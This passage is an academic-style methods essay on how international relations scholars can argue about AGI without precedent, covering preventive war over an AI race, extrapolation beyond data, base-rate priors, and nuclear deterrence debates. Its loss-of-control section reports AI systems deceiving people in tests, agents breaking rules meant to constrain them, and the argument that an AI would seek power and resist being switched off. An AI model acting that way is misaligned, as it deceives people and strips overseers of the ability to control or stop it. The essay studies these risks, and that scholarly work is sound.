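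Other contributors gave very different dates. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, predicted that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Sarah Kreps, an IR scholar, assumed in her chapter that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. The contributors disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Lindsay requires a single system that exceeds people in every area of cognition, while Brundage leaves out physical work.

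By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Rendall and colleagues also note that coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI itself. None of this meets Lindsay's strict definition of AGI, but it makes a near-zero chance of AGI by 2041 very hard to defend, and it makes Kreps's window look long.

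An author can avoid choosing between such forecasts by stating a conclusion that holds over a wide range of dates and definitions, as Fearon tries to do. He says his argument should apply to today's models as well as to superintelligence, and that it does not depend much on when AGI or superintelligence arrives.

### Uncertainty and leaders' beliefs

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes others feel less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this gets worse when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. With AI, telling them apart is even harder, because outsiders can't count code and training data the way they count missiles.

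Kreps takes her historical evidence from the early Cold War. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps concludes that reaching AGI quickly and fairly openly might be safer than a long, murky approach. AGI could also help leaders by simulating how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

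The Cold War is directly relevant to the first part of this claim, because it shows how states behave when they are unsure of each other. But the calm after 1962 may have had causes other than less uncertainty. For example, both sides also built forces that could survive a first strike. To separate the effect of uncertainty from other causes, Kreps would need to look at crises between states that knew a lot about each other and calm periods between states that knew little.

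The second part, about AGI as an aid to diplomacy, has no historical support. Kreps assumes that development will be open enough for governments and rival companies to follow each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. A race could easily destroy that openness. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, and Kreps concedes that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't. If development were fast and secret, the uncertain period would be shorter but more frightening.

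Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, separates what AGI can do from what leaders think it can do. A first strike with the help of AGI may not be technically possible, but a government might still attack because it fears one. In his chapter, Mueller sorts the ways to discourage such an attack into three kinds from deterrence theory: making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering rewards for restraint. A threat to retaliate is hard to make credible when the attack might be sabotage or a cyberattack that nobody can trace.

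This is an anticipation claim, so researchers can already look for evidence. Weisiger's conclusion needs the same evidence, because he thinks the military pursuit of AI will be destabilizing only if leaders believe the exaggerated claims made for it. His essay contains no evidence about whether they do.

### How a race to AGI becomes a question with cases

Burdette and Demelash (2025) do the most to tie AGI to existing IR research. In their working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (also circulated as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*), they examine whether a race to AGI would make war more likely.

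IR scholars who write about AGI begin by asking what states would do if technology forecasters are right that AGI will greatly change the balance of power. They leave it to others to judge whether engineers will build AGI.

They then treat the problem as one of preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later. Described this way, AGI is one of several things that can shift power between states, along with economic growth, new allies and nuclear weapons. Although no state has built AGI, states have often had to decide whether to attack a rival that was growing stronger.

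IR scholars who write about AGI can draw on a large body of research about war and nuclear proliferation. They cite Fearon's 1995 article on why states fight although war is costly for both sides. One of his answers is that a rising state can't make a believable promise not to exploit its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. They also cite studies of nuclear programs, such as a 2016 article in International Organization by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe on proliferation and preventive war. Researchers can compare attacks on nuclear programs, such as Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor, with cases where a state considered attacking but did not, as the United States did with China's program in the early 1960s.

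Burdette and Demelash used such work to build a framework of variables that raise or lower the risk of preventive war, and they applied it to three scenarios for how pressure to attack might lead to war over AGI. They found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that an attack by a state trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI looked more likely than an attack by a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly.

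The invented manuscript could use this method to answer a reviewer who asked for cases. But the manuscript is about attacks to stop a rival from getting AGI first, which Burdette and Demelash consider the less likely kind. Its author would have to weaken the thesis or explain why Burdette and Demelash are wrong.

The comparison with earlier power shifts has limits. A government that worries about a rival's bomb can look for reactors and enrichment plants, and a nuclear test shows that the bomb exists. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable, so leaders might not notice a shift in time or might imagine one that hadn't happened. Israel and Iraq are also a poor match for the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over what looks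 like harmless research, although they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

There is very little evidence on monopolies. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, though some Americans proposed this. This one case counts a little against the more likely of the two scenarios, but AGI might give its owner a much larger advantage than the few bombs of the 1940s gave the United States.

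Cases of preventive war bear only on the anticipation claim, and Burdette and Demelash take the arrival of AGI and its effect on power as given. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, likewise makes no judgment about whether or when AGI will emerge and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. It is reasonable to leave such questions to other researchers as long as the conclusions remain conditional. "If leaders expect AGI to bring dominance, the risk of war rises" is much easier to defend than the same claim without the condition.

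The condition also creates a problem for people who advise governments. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, took from the paper that a race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It asked whether policymakers should be told in detail how AI could change the world, since warning them might increase the risk of an attack. It wasn't fully convinced by the usual answer, that it would be crazy not to tell them.

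### Evidence about loss of control

Rendall and colleagues discuss three dangers in an AI race, which are losing the race, starting a war, and a lasting, general loss of control. They treat the last as the worst. Their evidence varies from claim to claim. Research on preventive war is little help with loss of control, because the threat would come from the AI systems themselves.

Some of their evidence is about present behavior. They argue that China does not yet seem to be racing toward superintelligence, and that the United States is not racing consistently either. They cite the lack of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, China's public statements, and American decisions to let Nvidia sell China some advanced chips. A skeptical reviewer could check all of this and might reply that a secret program would leave few public traces.

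To support their claims about loss of control itself, they use surveys, experiments, recent incidents and reasoning about goals. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The paper cites tests in which AI systems deceived people, and a 2026 incident in which AI agents broke rules meant to constrain them. It also argues that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from more power and from preventing people from switching it off, and compares this to theories in which states seek power to survive.

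That comparison will make sense to IR reviewers, but it doesn't prove the claim. Theories of state behavior are based on studies of states, and scholars still disagree about how much power states seek. Applying these theories to AI requires assuming that an AI system has stable goals and pursues them much as a government does. The experiments are more direct evidence, though they involve systems that people could still stop.

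Rendall and colleagues also reply to Fearon, who asked how anyone can define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. They answer that something hard to conceive of need not be improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, and biological warfare still became a real danger. Their reply is correct but a little unfair to Fearon, who raised the problem to explain why he would ask what a superintelligence could not do.

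They are also skeptical of that approach, and suggest that people who wonder whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. If so, Fearon's limits are less reassuring than they seem. But the same comparison would undermine any specific prediction about superintelligence, including that it would seek power, so an author can't use it to dismiss only the reassuring arguments.

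Their strongest argument may be that the danger deserves attention even if it is improbable, because the losses would be so large. This doesn't require a historical case, but it does require a reason to take loss of control more seriously than the countless other catastrophes people can imagine. The incidents and the warnings of many AI researchers give some reason to do so.

### What reviews of the literature have found

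In 2024, *International Studies Review* published a forum, a set of short connected articles, on AI and IR. In its introduction, *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari sorted existing research by its focus on war, on laws and norms, or on strategy. They judged that AI so far seemed to deepen existing rivalries and inequalities more than it overturned them. They wrote before the advances of 2025 and 2026, and most of the research they covered was about systems narrower than AGI.

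Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen were more critical in their contribution to the forum. They thought writing on AI resembled early IR work on cyber conflict, in which authors reasoned from the technical features of cyberspace "in the absence of empirical evidence". They also thought too much of it amounted to the claim that AI would make war bigger, faster and smarter. They advised scholars to study the organizations that adopt AI, since those would do most to determine its effects. Researchers can already observe those organizations, so studying them would provide evidence that arguments from technical features lack.

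Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) surveyed peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries, of which 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that were not mainly on the subject. The sample covers all disciplines, so it doesn't show what IR reviewers accept.

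Bareis and colleagues found that IR scholars who write about AGI make bold claims with little support. Many gave probabilities or dates for AGI or for a catastrophe, and Bareis and colleagues thought the numbers made speculation look precise. One author put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5 percent, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Some papers assumed that machines would become conscious. Almost none considered the chips, money and political conditions that AI development depends on. The reviewers also complained that the authors ignored history and other disciplines.

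At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81 papers, but their review is an interpretation and doesn't report counts, such as how many papers gave a probability without explaining it. Its tone is also hostile in places, as when it describes some authors' confidence as "almost messianic". Some of its criticism overlooks more careful work, such as that of Rendall and colleagues, who say explicitly that an AI would not have to be conscious to be dangerous.

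Even so, all 81 papers passed peer review, so journals in other fields do publish arguments about AI catastrophe without historical cases. IR authors are also well placed to fill the gap that Bareis and colleagues complain about most, because IR scholars already study export controls, chip factories in Taiwan and the influence of large technology companies. An author could build an argument about AGI on these subjects before making any claim about what AGI would do.

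## Why is it hard to support a claim about something that has never happened?

Research on chips, money and export controls can support much of an argument about AGI, but an author who wants to say what AGI would do must eventually go beyond anything that has happened. The further the author goes, the more the conclusions depend on assumptions rather than data. Methodologists call this problem model dependence.

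The best-known treatment in IR is King and Zeng's 2007 article in ISQ. *When Can History Be Our Guide?* examines which questions a given set of data can answer. Gary King had also co-written *Designing Social Inquiry* and had done a lot to get IR scholars to collect data. King and Zeng treat forecasts, "what if" questions and causal claims as versions of one problem, because each concerns a situation missing from the data, which they call a counterfactual.

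### Two curves through the same points

Suppose a researcher has measured an outcome, y, at many values of x between 1 and 2. A straight line (y = 3x) and a curve (y = x² + 2) both seem to fit.

| x | 3x | x² + 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| 6 | 18 | 38 | 20 |

The two formulas never differ by more than 0.25 between x = 1 and x = 2. If the measurements are often off by half a unit, a modest sample won't show which formula is right, and the choice hardly matters for predictions in that range. But at x = 6 one formula gives 18 and the other 38, so the prediction depends on which one the researcher picks.

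The usual statistical safeguards don't help. A confidence interval shows how uncertain a prediction is if the formula is right, so it leaves out the chance that the formula is wrong. In a similar example from King and Zeng, the intervals around one curve excluded the other curve's predictions over much of the range outside the data. They also point out that a model can produce a prediction from any number entered into it. If each year of education adds $1,000 to annual income in a straight-line model, 50 more years would add $50,000.

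Predictions between observed points (interpolation) are usually safer than predictions beyond them (extrapolation). King and Zeng imagine a researcher who knows how much foreign aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three. The amount for two disasters is probably near those amounts, because a curve relating aid to disasters has to pass through both known points. The amount for four could be almost anything, because there is no known point beyond three to limit the curve.

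King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved that the farther a question lies from the data, the more the answers from reasonable models can differ. The proof covers nearly every model political scientists use, but it assumes that the outcome changes without sudden jumps. Some people argue that AGI development will involve such a jump, for example that AI progress will speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research. If they are right, even data from just before the jump would be a poor guide to what comes after it.

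### Inside every range but outside the data

It is harder to see whether a question goes beyond the data when there are several variables instead of one, because the question can have ordinary values on every variable and still describe something unlike any observed case. King and Zeng check for this with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data points. If the points were nails in a board, the hull would be a rubber band stretched around them. Answering a question that falls inside the hull requires only interpolation.

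As an invented example, we could score technologies from 1 to 10 on destructive power and on ease of copying. The bicycle gets 1 and 1, the atomic bomb 10 and 1, and a word processor 1 and 10. The convex hull of these three points is a triangle, in which the two scores never add up to more than 11. If someone expects AGI to score 8 on both, each score is within the observed range, since the bomb is more destructive and the word processor is easier to copy. But the two scores add up to 16, so AGI falls outside the hull.

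An author who cites a separate precedent for each feature of a new technology could easily miss that none of those precedents combines the features. Nuclear weapons are evidence of how states handle a very destructive technology that is hard to copy, and software is evidence of how they handle a less destructive one that is easy to copy. In neither case did a state face a technology that was both very destructive and easy to copy.

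The problem gets worse if the researcher adds a score for the ability to make and carry out plans without people. The bicycle, the bomb and the word processor all score 1. Any technology that scores higher is outside the hull, whatever its other scores. Adding thousands more technologies that score 1 would not change this.

The result of the hull test depends on which variables the researcher includes. Someone who thinks planning ability makes no difference to how states behave could leave it out, and AGI would look closer to past cases. The test can't show whether planning ability matters, because the researcher has to choose the variables before running it.

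The hull test also gives only a yes or no, even though a point just outside the hull may have plenty of data nearby and a point inside may be far from any. King and Zeng therefore add a measure of distance. They take the gap between two cases on each variable as a share of that variable's range, then average across the variables. A distance of 0.3 means that the two cases differ, on average, by 30 percent of each variable's range. They then calculate how much of the data lies close to the case being asked about.

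### Democracy and UN peacebuilding

King and Zeng applied these checks to two subjects that IR scholars had studied with real data. One was the effect of democracy, for which they used a large dataset built for a US government project on why states fail. Each row covers one country in one year, and the variables include trade, infant mortality, population density and the size of the military.

Some questions fell inside the hull of the data, such as whether Poland would have fared differently if it had gone back to autocracy in 1990. The dataset contained autocracies that resembled Poland in other ways, so a researcher could compare them with Poland. A similar question about Canada in 1996 fell outside the hull because the dataset contained no autocracy much like Canada. Whether a question about a single country fell inside the hull could also change over time. Moving Haiti from partial to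 full democracy was inside the hull in the early 1990s but well outside it by 1996, after conditions there had worsened.

King and Zeng then switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy. Of the resulting 5,814 imagined country-years, only 28.4 percent fell inside the hull. The share was 53.6 percent for democracies that became autocracies and 17.6 percent for autocracies that became democracies. Scholars who estimate the average effect of democracy across all countries usually ask these questions without noticing. Having thousands of rows of data doesn't solve the problem if few of them resemble the situation the scholars are asking about.

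The other subject was UN peacebuilding after civil wars. In a 2000 APSR article, Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis had studied 124 civil wars since the Second World War. Only seven of the wars had a large UN mission that also did civilian work such as running elections, but Doyle and Sambanis found that such missions made the odds of a successful peace 23 times higher.

For each war, King and Zeng asked what would have happened if the UN had done the opposite of what it did. None of these counterfactuals fell inside the convex hull of the data (the region spanned by the observed cases), and on average only 1.3 percent of the data lay near each one. For instance, every war with a large UN mission also had a signed peace treaty, compared with about 20 percent of the other wars. A researcher therefore could not observe how such a mission would do without a treaty, and had to rely on the model's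 assumptions to estimate it.

To show the consequences, King and Zeng changed one detail of the original model, which assumed that a mission's effect did not depend on how long the war had lasted, apart from a slight variation built into this type of model. They added a term that let the effect vary with the war's length. The new model fit the data about as well, and its predictions were nearly identical for all but six wars. But when they reversed whether each war had a UN mission, the two models' predictions were largely unrelated. The original model implied that a mission helps most after a short war, while the new one implied that a mission hardly helps after a short war.

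An official deciding where to send peacekeepers could reach opposite decisions depending on which of two models they used, and the historical data gave no grounds for choosing between them. King and Zeng argued that this dataset could not support the conclusion, but they did not prefer either model or claim that peacekeeping fails. If this can happen with data on more than a hundred real civil wars, an author writing about AGI has little hope of getting a firm answer from past technologies alone.

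### The reply from Sambanis

Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides objected in the journal *Political Analysis* that the hull test was too strict. They wanted to define extrapolation by the values that could occur in the population the data came from, even if those values did not appear in the sample. They also noted that more of the data falls outside the hull when a study has many variables and few cases.

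King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, answered that researchers almost never know the wider population. If the data contain only the values 0, 1 and 3, a researcher could assume that they come from a distribution that allows any whole number from zero up. By Sambanis and Michaelides's definition, a prediction for 200 would then not count as extrapolation, although the nearest observation is 3. King and Zeng also thought the test should be strict for studies with many variables. If a researcher splits each of ten variables into ten groups, it takes ten billion cases to have one for every combination.

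King and Zeng make the stronger case, though their critics have a point about how people might use the test. A reviewer can put almost any question outside the convex hull of the data by adding enough variables, so failing the test is not a good reason to reject a study. King and Zeng grant that their measures may be too conservative for a researcher who actually knows the right model and the population. But applying the critics' approach to AGI would require assuming that it comes from the same population as the steam engine and the atomic bomb, which is roughly what people disagree about.

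### Seventy-seven quiet years

There is more evidence about nuclear war than about AGI takeover, although neither has happened and people often discuss them as if the evidence were equally thin. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Each of the 77 years to 2026 was a trial, meaning an occasion on which a full nuclear exchange could have happened, and none did. There have been no such trials for AGI takeover so far, at least under the stricter definitions of AGI.

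Trials without an event still contain information. Suppose the chance of a full nuclear exchange is p in every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through 77 years is then (1 − p)⁷⁷. If p were 10 percent, this would be about 0.03 percent, so 10 percent is hard to believe. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which 77 quiet years would happen only 5 percent of the time:

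(1 − p)⁷⁷ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.8 percent a year.

That is an upper limit and not a best guess. To get a best guess, a researcher needs a prior, meaning a view of the likely values of p before looking at the record. One convenient type of prior works like a stock of imaginary trials that the researcher adds to the real ones. With a imaginary events and b imaginary non-events, the estimate is:

(a + real events) / (a + b + real trials).

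The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p as equally likely at the start, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the data. His rule gives 1/79, or about 1.3 percent a year. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to very low and very high values, adds half of each, which gives 0.5/78, or about 0.64 percent.

The table also includes two people with strong opinions. The optimist starts with one imaginary event in 100 trials, and the pessimist starts with nine in 10 trials.

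| Method | After 77 quiet years | With no trials |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent upper bound | 3.8% | 100% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.3% | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.64% | 50% |
| Optimist | 0.56% | 1% |
| Pessimist | 10.3% | 90% |

The 77 years moved the pessimist from 90 percent to about 10, though the pessimist and the optimist still disagree. With no trials, neither would change their estimate. Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior give 50 percent only because both start evenly balanced, so the figure contains no information about the world. The upper bound is 100 percent because no value of p conflicts with an empty record.

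Even the nuclear figures vary widely. At 3.8 percent a year, an exchange would become more likely than not within 18 years, but at 0.64 percent that would take more than a century.

Estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war based on 77 years without one treat those years as equally dangerous and independent, which they plainly weren't. The risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most years since, and what leaders learned from that crisis affected the years that followed. If nearly all the danger came from ten serious crises, there would be ten trials instead of 77, and the upper bound would be about 26 percent per crisis. IR scholars who study nuclear war have therefore looked closely at what happened inside the crises rather than relying on a count of quiet years.

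An author could try the same arithmetic on AI. Researchers founded the field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and in the 70 years since, people have not permanently lost control of AI systems in general. Laplace's rule gives a risk of 1/72, or 1.4 percent, a year. But a chess program in 1975 had no way of taking lasting control, so 1975 should not count as a trial. The formula still gives a result because it counts every year as a trial, whether or not the event could have happened that year.

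### When does a non-event count as evidence?

Researchers who compare a few cases face the same difficulty. To explain revolutions, they need some countries that did not have one, but almost every country in almost every year qualifies. In *The Possibility Principle* (2004), Mahoney and Goertz advised them to use only cases in which the outcome was possible. Theda Skocpol had already followed this rule in her 1979 study of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. She compared them with six cases where no revolution took place, but left out countries such as the United States in 1900, where a social revolution was never likely.

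In *A Tale of Two Cultures*, Mahoney and Goertz (2006) explained that qualitative researchers seldom study cases where both the supposed causes and the outcome are absent, because there are far too many of them and they reveal little about the theory. The most useful negative case is one where all the causes were present and the outcome still didn't happen, because it counts directly against the theory. Statistical researchers usually keep all the cases, since more variation gives more precise estimates. Mahoney and Goertz thought both practices made sense, because statistical researchers want to estimate average effects and qualitative researchers want to explain particular outcomes.

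One of the most common arguments against worrying about loss of control is that people have invented thousands of technologies and none has escaped. Suppose a skeptic lists 1,000 such inventions. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one escapes is 1 in 1,002. But if 995 of them, like the bicycle and the zipper, could never have escaped, only the other five count as evidence, and the estimate rises to 1 in 7.

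Mahoney and Goertz would normally keep a past technology as a case if at least one of the proposed causes was clearly present. People who worry about AI usually point to its ability to copy itself, to act faster than people can react, and to pursue goals against resistance. Computer worms can copy themselves, and trading software acts faster than people can react, so both seem to qualify.

But both have also slipped out of control for a while. In November 1988 a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread to thousands of computers, and he could not stop it. Administrators cleaned it up within days. The worm is a positive case for a claim about brief, local losses of control, but it is hard to count it as a negative case for a claim about a lasting, general loss, because the program had no way to resist the people who deleted it.

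Living things are a closer precedent in one respect, because they show that people can fail to regain control of something that reproduces by itself, even when it is far less intelligent than they are. Settlers released rabbits in Australia in 1859, and fences, poison and imported diseases have never got rid of them. However, the loss of control was limited to the rabbits, and it didn't result from any planning on their part.

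So the skeptic is left with a few cases, some of which count against the skeptic's view. Someone who believes the danger comes only from systems that can plan would exclude all of these too, leaving no trials.

*Negative Case Selection*, an appendix to a study of when governments intervene for reasons of economic nationalism and geopolitical competition, objects that the principle requires the researcher to decide how much of a cause makes an outcome possible, a choice that is always open to argument. The appendix adds that irrelevant cases tend to hide a real relationship rather than create a false one, so a relationship that survives them may be stronger than it looks. This helps somewhat when a researcher is looking for a pattern among cases that include the outcome, but not with AGI, where the outcome has never happened and irrelevant cases push the estimate toward zero.

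Using historical cases to make claims about AGI also risks circular reasoning. To decide whether the steam engine could have escaped control, a researcher needs a theory of what makes technologies escape control, but the cases were supposed to test that theory. An author can't avoid this problem completely, but can reduce it by stating the causes first, then listing the technologies that have them, including any that count against the thesis.

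The claim that states will attack a rival close to building AGI is easier to support, because governments that considered attacking a rival's nuclear program but held back are proper negative cases.

### Records that only survivors can write

An event that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it, so any historian will find that humanity has never gone extinct, whether the danger was large or small. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have wiped them out.

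It is less clear how much to correct for the fact that only survivors can study the record. Suppose there are 100 planets where the risk of a war that kills everyone is 1 percent a year, and 100 where it is 5 percent. After 77 years, about 46 of the safer planets and two of the more dangerous ones still have people on them. Historians on all 48 report that there has never been such a war. A historian who doesn't know which group their planet belongs to could reason that it is probably one of the 46, so survival is good evidence of safety. Someone else could reply that survival is not evidence either way, because no historian could have observed anything else.

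Philosophers still disagree about which way of reasoning is right. The first seems more natural for the historian on the planet, since survival was more likely where the risk was low. But it would be a mistake to treat a record of survival as if anyone could have observed the alternative.

The dispute matters less for the nuclear record than it may seem, because even a full nuclear exchange would probably leave survivors in some countries, and some of them would write about it. A correction would be larger for human extinction, or for a loss of control so complete that nobody was free to publish on it. A claim about such an event should not rely on the fact that it hasn't happened yet.

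### What an author can still argue

Data on past technologies therefore cannot settle whether a claim about AGI is true or false. King and Zeng's examples of questions far from the data include how bad a third world war would be and what would happen to military conflict in a world without nation states. They think scholars should keep asking such questions, using theory or new data, as long as they say how much of the answer comes from assumptions.

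Theory can sometimes give a researcher a reason to prefer one extrapolation when the data can't. If the points between x = 1 and x = 2 recorded how far a ball had rolled down a slope, physics would give the researcher a good reason to choose the curve over the straight line. IR has nothing as reliable as physics, but it has theories with a record of success in some settings. Fearon's point about the promises of rising states, for example, does not depend on where those states get their power, so it may still hold when the power comes from AGI.

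Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, offers some practical rules for counterfactuals about the past, such as whether the First World War would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had lived. Levy thinks the best counterfactuals start from a small, easily imagined change, predict only a short way ahead, and use generalizations that researchers have already tested. They also allow for people's reactions pushing events back toward their old course, and are compared with other possible outcomes.

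The arrival of AGI is a large change, so no argument about it will meet all of these rules, though some will do much better than others. An author who claims that a government with AGI would try to keep it from its rivals in the first year has to explain one step, and can draw on how governments have treated other military secrets. An author who claims that AGI would lead to a permanent world government has to account for decades of reactions by other states, any of which could change the result. The rule about reactions is especially hard for the hypothetical manuscript to meet. Its thesis requires that a rival could never close the gap, so the author has to explain why theft, copying, sabotage and alliances would all fail.

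Levy also describes a use of counterfactuals that does not require a realistic starting point. A scholar can work out what a theory implies under conditions that have never existed, to learn what its supporters are committed to. For instance, a realist who believes that states always balance against a rising power could ask what the theory predicts if one state's power doubles in a month. If other states would have no time to respond, the theory may rest on an unnoticed assumption that power shifts slowly. The exercise can't show that power will ever double in a month. However, Levy's article appeared in Security Studies, so an author who submits there can cite it when a reviewer calls the whole approach speculation.

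Skeptics who say that AGI will change international politics slowly, because every earlier technology did, are also extrapolating beyond the cases we have observed. They may well be right, since most predictions of a sudden break with the past have failed. But those predictions were mostly about things that resembled what came before, so we can't tell from their failure whether AGI will ​follow the same pattern.

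Extrapolating in a straight line can also produce absurd results. King and Zeng end their reply to Sambanis and Michaelides with Mark Twain's joke that science gives "wholesale returns of conjecture out of such a trifling investment of fact." The lower Mississippi had been getting shorter by about 1.3 miles a year, so Twain calculated that it must have been 1.3 million miles long a million years earlier and would be less than two miles long in 742 years.

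Twain's forecast is ridiculous because people know how rivers work. The river was getting shorter because it cut through its own bends, and it would eventually run out of them. If a reviewer expects AGI to arrive without much disruption, they should be able to point to a comparable limit, such as the years that armies and companies take to reorganize around a new technology. An author who expects a sudden break should be able to explain why those delays would not apply this time.

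## How did the field study nuclear war and cyberwar without cases?

No two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war, but strategists have been writing about one since 1946. The first strategists had to reason well beyond anything that had happened, as authors writing about AGI do now. Later scholars could also study the crises, false alarms and accidents of the Cold War, none of which led to nuclear war. The debate on cyberwar moved from argument to data much faster.

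### Reasoning from two bombs

Only the United States had atomic bombs when the strategist Bernard Brodie edited *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). He started from the facts that a single bomb could destroy much of a city, no defense was likely to stop every bomber, and other states would eventually build bombs too. He reasoned that if two states could each destroy the other's cities even after suffering an attack, neither could gain by starting a war. He concluded that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to prevent wars. Scholars still disagree about his further argument that if 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck a country, its enemy would gain little by having 6,000.

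The economist Thomas Schelling took this reasoning further in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a homeowner with a gun comes downstairs at night and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may worry that the other is about to shoot out of fear, and each person's worry makes the other's more reasonable. Schelling argued that two nuclear states could end up in the same position. Weapons that could survive a surprise attack would make both states safer, because neither would have to rush to strike first. The hypothetical manuscript about attacking a rival close to AGI relies on similar logic.

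Strategists often describe a nuclear crisis as a game of Chicken. Each state can hold back or challenge the other. Each ranks the results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with state A's ranking listed first.

| | B holds back | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A challenges | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Frank Zagare uses this game in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* to show a flaw in the classic argument. If A challenges, B gets 2 by giving in and 1 by fighting, so a rational B gives in. A knows this and has no reason to hold back. The peaceful result is therefore not a Nash equilibrium (a result that neither side could improve on by changing only its own choice). To explain why both hold back, a theorist has to assume that states are rational when threatened but irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

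Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". B can take steps, such as putting its forces on alert, that raise the risk of a nuclear war starting without anyone choosing it, so it doesn't have to threaten to start one on purpose. Suppose a challenge leads to war with probability p and otherwise to victory. If the rankings were real amounts, A's expected payoff from a challenge would be 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, which is worse than the 3 it gets by not challenging once p is above one third. If war were worth −100 instead of 1, a risk of about 1 percent would be enough to deter A. The result depends on how bad A's leaders think a war would be, which can't be learned from the game.

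In 1979 Jervis called deterrence theory the most important American theory of international relations because it was simple and powerful. He also thought it had many faults. It was unclear where the theory stopped applying, and it offered no help with changing an enemy's motives or using rewards.

### The 1989 exchange in World Politics

By then scholars also had crises to study. Alexander George and Richard Smoke had published a 1974 book on American attempts at deterrence, from the Berlin blockade to the Cuban missile crisis. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein studied leaders who had challenged another state's commitments, often because they faced pressure at home or misread the other side. Several of these scholars concluded that the deductive theory had failed.

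In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, Achen and Snidal (1989) defended the theory against critics who had tested it with case studies. They granted that theorists need case studies to suggest variables and supply the background knowledge for statistical tests. But they thought the critics' sample was hopelessly biased, because a study of crises leaves out the cases where deterrence worked and no crisis occurred.

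Scholars disagreed about what counted as a failure of deterrence. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island held by the American-backed government on Taiwan. Bruce Russett counted the crisis as a success for deterrence, George and Smoke counted it as a failure, and Lebow left it out because he didn't consider it acute enough.

Achen and Snidal required only that leaders act as if they calculated like economists, so they gave little weight to leaders' own accounts of their motives. But their confidence went beyond what their theory had established. In a footnote, they quoted a colleague's remark that "the rational theory of deterrence" doesn't exist, because nobody had fully solved the underlying game. They thought the theory's main conclusions were foreseeable anyway.

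George and Smoke (1989), in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, quoted this footnote in reply and objected that the theory could not predict how any particular crisis would turn out. A government that wants to change the status quo often has several ways to do it, from a small probe to an open attack, and a threat that prevents one may not prevent another. Deterrence also fails for different reasons in different cases, so they doubted that scholars could find one general law.

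Lebow and Stein, in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, attacked deterrence theorists' usual assumptions that a challenger takes risks for gain, is free of domestic pressure, and knows whether it is the challenger or the defender. Case studies suggested that such challengers were fairly rare. Jervis, in *Rational Deterrence*, thought that many of the case findings were compatible with some version of the theory, but that others could not be reconciled with rational behavior. He added that a leader's values and beliefs come from outside the theory, so researchers have to study them.

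Fearon (2002) later traced the dispute to this selection effect. A challenger that goes ahead although the defender is clearly committed is probably very determined, so a further threat is unlikely to stop it. Among the crises that do occur, the most credible late threats therefore tend to fail, and a scholar who studied only those crises could easily conclude that credible threats don't work.

Achen and Snidal were right about the sample, but their critics were right that deduction alone couldn't show what a particular government would do. An author who deduces that states will attack a rival close to AGI has the same problem, because the deduction can show that fear would give those states a reason to attack, but not that their leaders will be afraid enough to do it.

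### Two datasets with opposite results

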